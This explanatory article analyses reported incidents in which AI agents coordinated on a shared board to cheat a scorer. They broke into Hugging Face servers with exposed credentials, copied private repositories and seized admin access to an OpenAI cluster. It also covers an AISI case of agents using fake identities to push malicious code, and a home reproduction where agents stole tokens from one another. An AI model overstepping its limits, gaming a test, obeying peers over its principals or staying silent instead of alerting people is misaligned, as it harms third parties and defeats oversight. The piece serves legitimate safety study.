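The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped it held data about how ExploitGym worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login details for the site exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed that this worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The 90% figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

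Wijk and colleagues had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
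| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. However, OpenAI describes agents that refused to take part after seeing the board, and some that took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

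The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, but found little that helped them with the scorer. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' model had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, so the attack is not evidence that such groups abandon their goal or break up if left alone. In the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI began to stop the tests only after an alert on 19 July.

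### How far the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could read what the agents had written but could not query the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. So they could not put a fresh copy of an agent in the same position without the board, or with one message removed, to see what difference the other agents had made.

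Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They worry that its summaries made the agents seem more honest or better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The message count comes from simple text searches and is fairly reliable, but the figure of 700 attackers and the table of motives depend on the model's judgement, and the investigators did not have time to check the motives carefully.

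OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation left out the earlier boards in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and how training had produced the behaviour. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own analysis of the causes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators write that they have flagged any important omissions.

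### Why the agents organised themselves

A shared obstacle explains much of the agents' behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join. An agent stops once it solves its task, so a stuck agent spends longer looking for alternatives and is more likely to find the board.

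Being stuck was not enough to make an agent join the board, though. If OpenAI spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them were assigned one of the 198 unsolved tasks, which is several times the number that joined. Many may have run out of budget before joining. Being stuck also doesn't explain why agents asked strangers for help.

Training may explain this. OpenAI trains its models to split work among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. It believes the models carried this habit over to situations without the tool. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of the agents' training also took place while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned from it directly.

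This would explain how quickly agents understood the board and how readily they accepted orders from one another. But the evidence is a correlation within one training run. A stronger test would compare two versions of the model that differ only in whether they were trained in teamwork. Of the agents involved, 95% ran on the research model, but that doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched.

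Agents also seem to have imitated one another. One justified continuing the attack by saying that its task was impossible and "peers doing it". Another decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The sudden jump in participation looks like the tipping points that appear when agents follow a majority.

However, the jump may have a simpler explanation. Nearly all the agents were looking for information about the scorer, and they all learned at about the same time of a new place to look for it. Each might have joined on hearing this news even if no other agent had. Researchers could test this by giving isolated agents the same news and telling only half of them that hundreds of others had already joined. The table of motives suggests that the news mattered more, since 97 agents were interested in the scorer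 and 21 in helping others, but an agent can follow a crowd without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Selection makes the 90% figure less striking. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that looked at the board and soon left may also be missing from the 533. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched, at most 3.5% if there were at least 20,000. So the figure indicates how agents behaved once they had joined a group of cheats, not how a typical agent would behave.

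The best experimental evidence comes from tests OpenAI ran after the incident to measure how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. These preliminary tests show that a model's behaviour depends heavily on context, but OpenAI has not reported whether the agents could read messages from other agents. The tests may therefore show how to stop agents from starting such a group, but not how an agent would behave after finding one.

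### Mythos 5 and a home-made reproduction

A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests that OpenAI's training cannot be the whole explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. One agent posted public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

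Across the whole test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The worst was an attempt to use fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. The nine runs are not independent evidence of how often Mythos 5 does such things, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

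The circumstances resembled OpenAI's in some ways. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, the challenge was hard, and an error in the instructions made some agents believe that they could not solve it by permitted means. But agents broke the limits even in some runs where they had what they needed. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it reports nothing like the board's coordinators or division of labour. The case is evidence that models from different companies will use traces left by other agents, but much weaker evidence that they will organise on a large scale.

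*The agents, they just want to talk*, a September post by the blogger snats, described an attempt to reproduce the behaviour at home. Five GPT-5.6 agents shared a folder and a pool of tokens, which they needed in order to keep writing. In one run, they raced to claim tokens from the pool, then began leaving notes and trying to cooperate. In another, each agent had to sign its messages. The agents discovered they could take tokens from one another, and one took 1,750 from a peer. They also used a public file to plan thefts together.

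This is weak evidence about whether agents organise spontaneously, because their instructions were to read the folder, leave notes there and "live as long as possible", and they had no task to get stuck on. With five agents and no repeated trials, the difference between the two runs could also be chance. But the thefts contrast usefully with OpenAI's board, where each agent had its own budget and could share a discovery without losing it. Agents competing for the same budget might have shared much less.

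### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others (formation). Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it (drift). When something destroys some groups but not others, the survivors will tend to be the most persistent and best hidden (selection). He considers the evidence from the OpenAI incident mixed. The two detailed reports, published the same day as his argument, provide more evidence to test it against.

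The agents looked for help mainly after getting stuck, as his account of formation predicts. But they were stuck because their tasks were broken, and their goal of passing a test was modest. Anderson expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck will increasingly be those with ambitious goals. That may be true when tasks are merely difficult, but even a better model can't solve an impossible one. As long as developers accidentally set impossible tasks, groups can also form around small goals.

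Anderson acknowledges that the group stayed focused on its test rather than drifting. The later reports complicate this slightly, because some agents stopped considering their own tasks and collected access and login details that might be useful to the group. One remarked that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Their methods became far more ambitious, but there is little sign that their final goal did. The early coordinator appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the software the test used, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

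The argument from selection is the weakest of the three. Anderson's example is that the agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI erased the first one. But OpenAI started new runs, in which agents with the same tendencies did the same thing again. Erasing messages had not filtered out the more timid agents. Persistence also doesn't imply ambition, since these agents worked for days to pass a test. Training is a more plausible source of selection, because it rewarded some agents that had communicated without permission. That would make later models more willing to form groups, but wouldn't necessarily give those groups larger goals.

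The incident therefore better supports a different concern, that a large group can do serious damage while pursuing a small goal. To test Anderson's claim, researchers could give agents in a sealed environment goals of different sizes, all equally hard to reach alone, and record which agents recruit the most help. They would also need to count each agent's recruitment attempts, since Anderson notes that an ambitious goal might spread further simply because its holders try more often.
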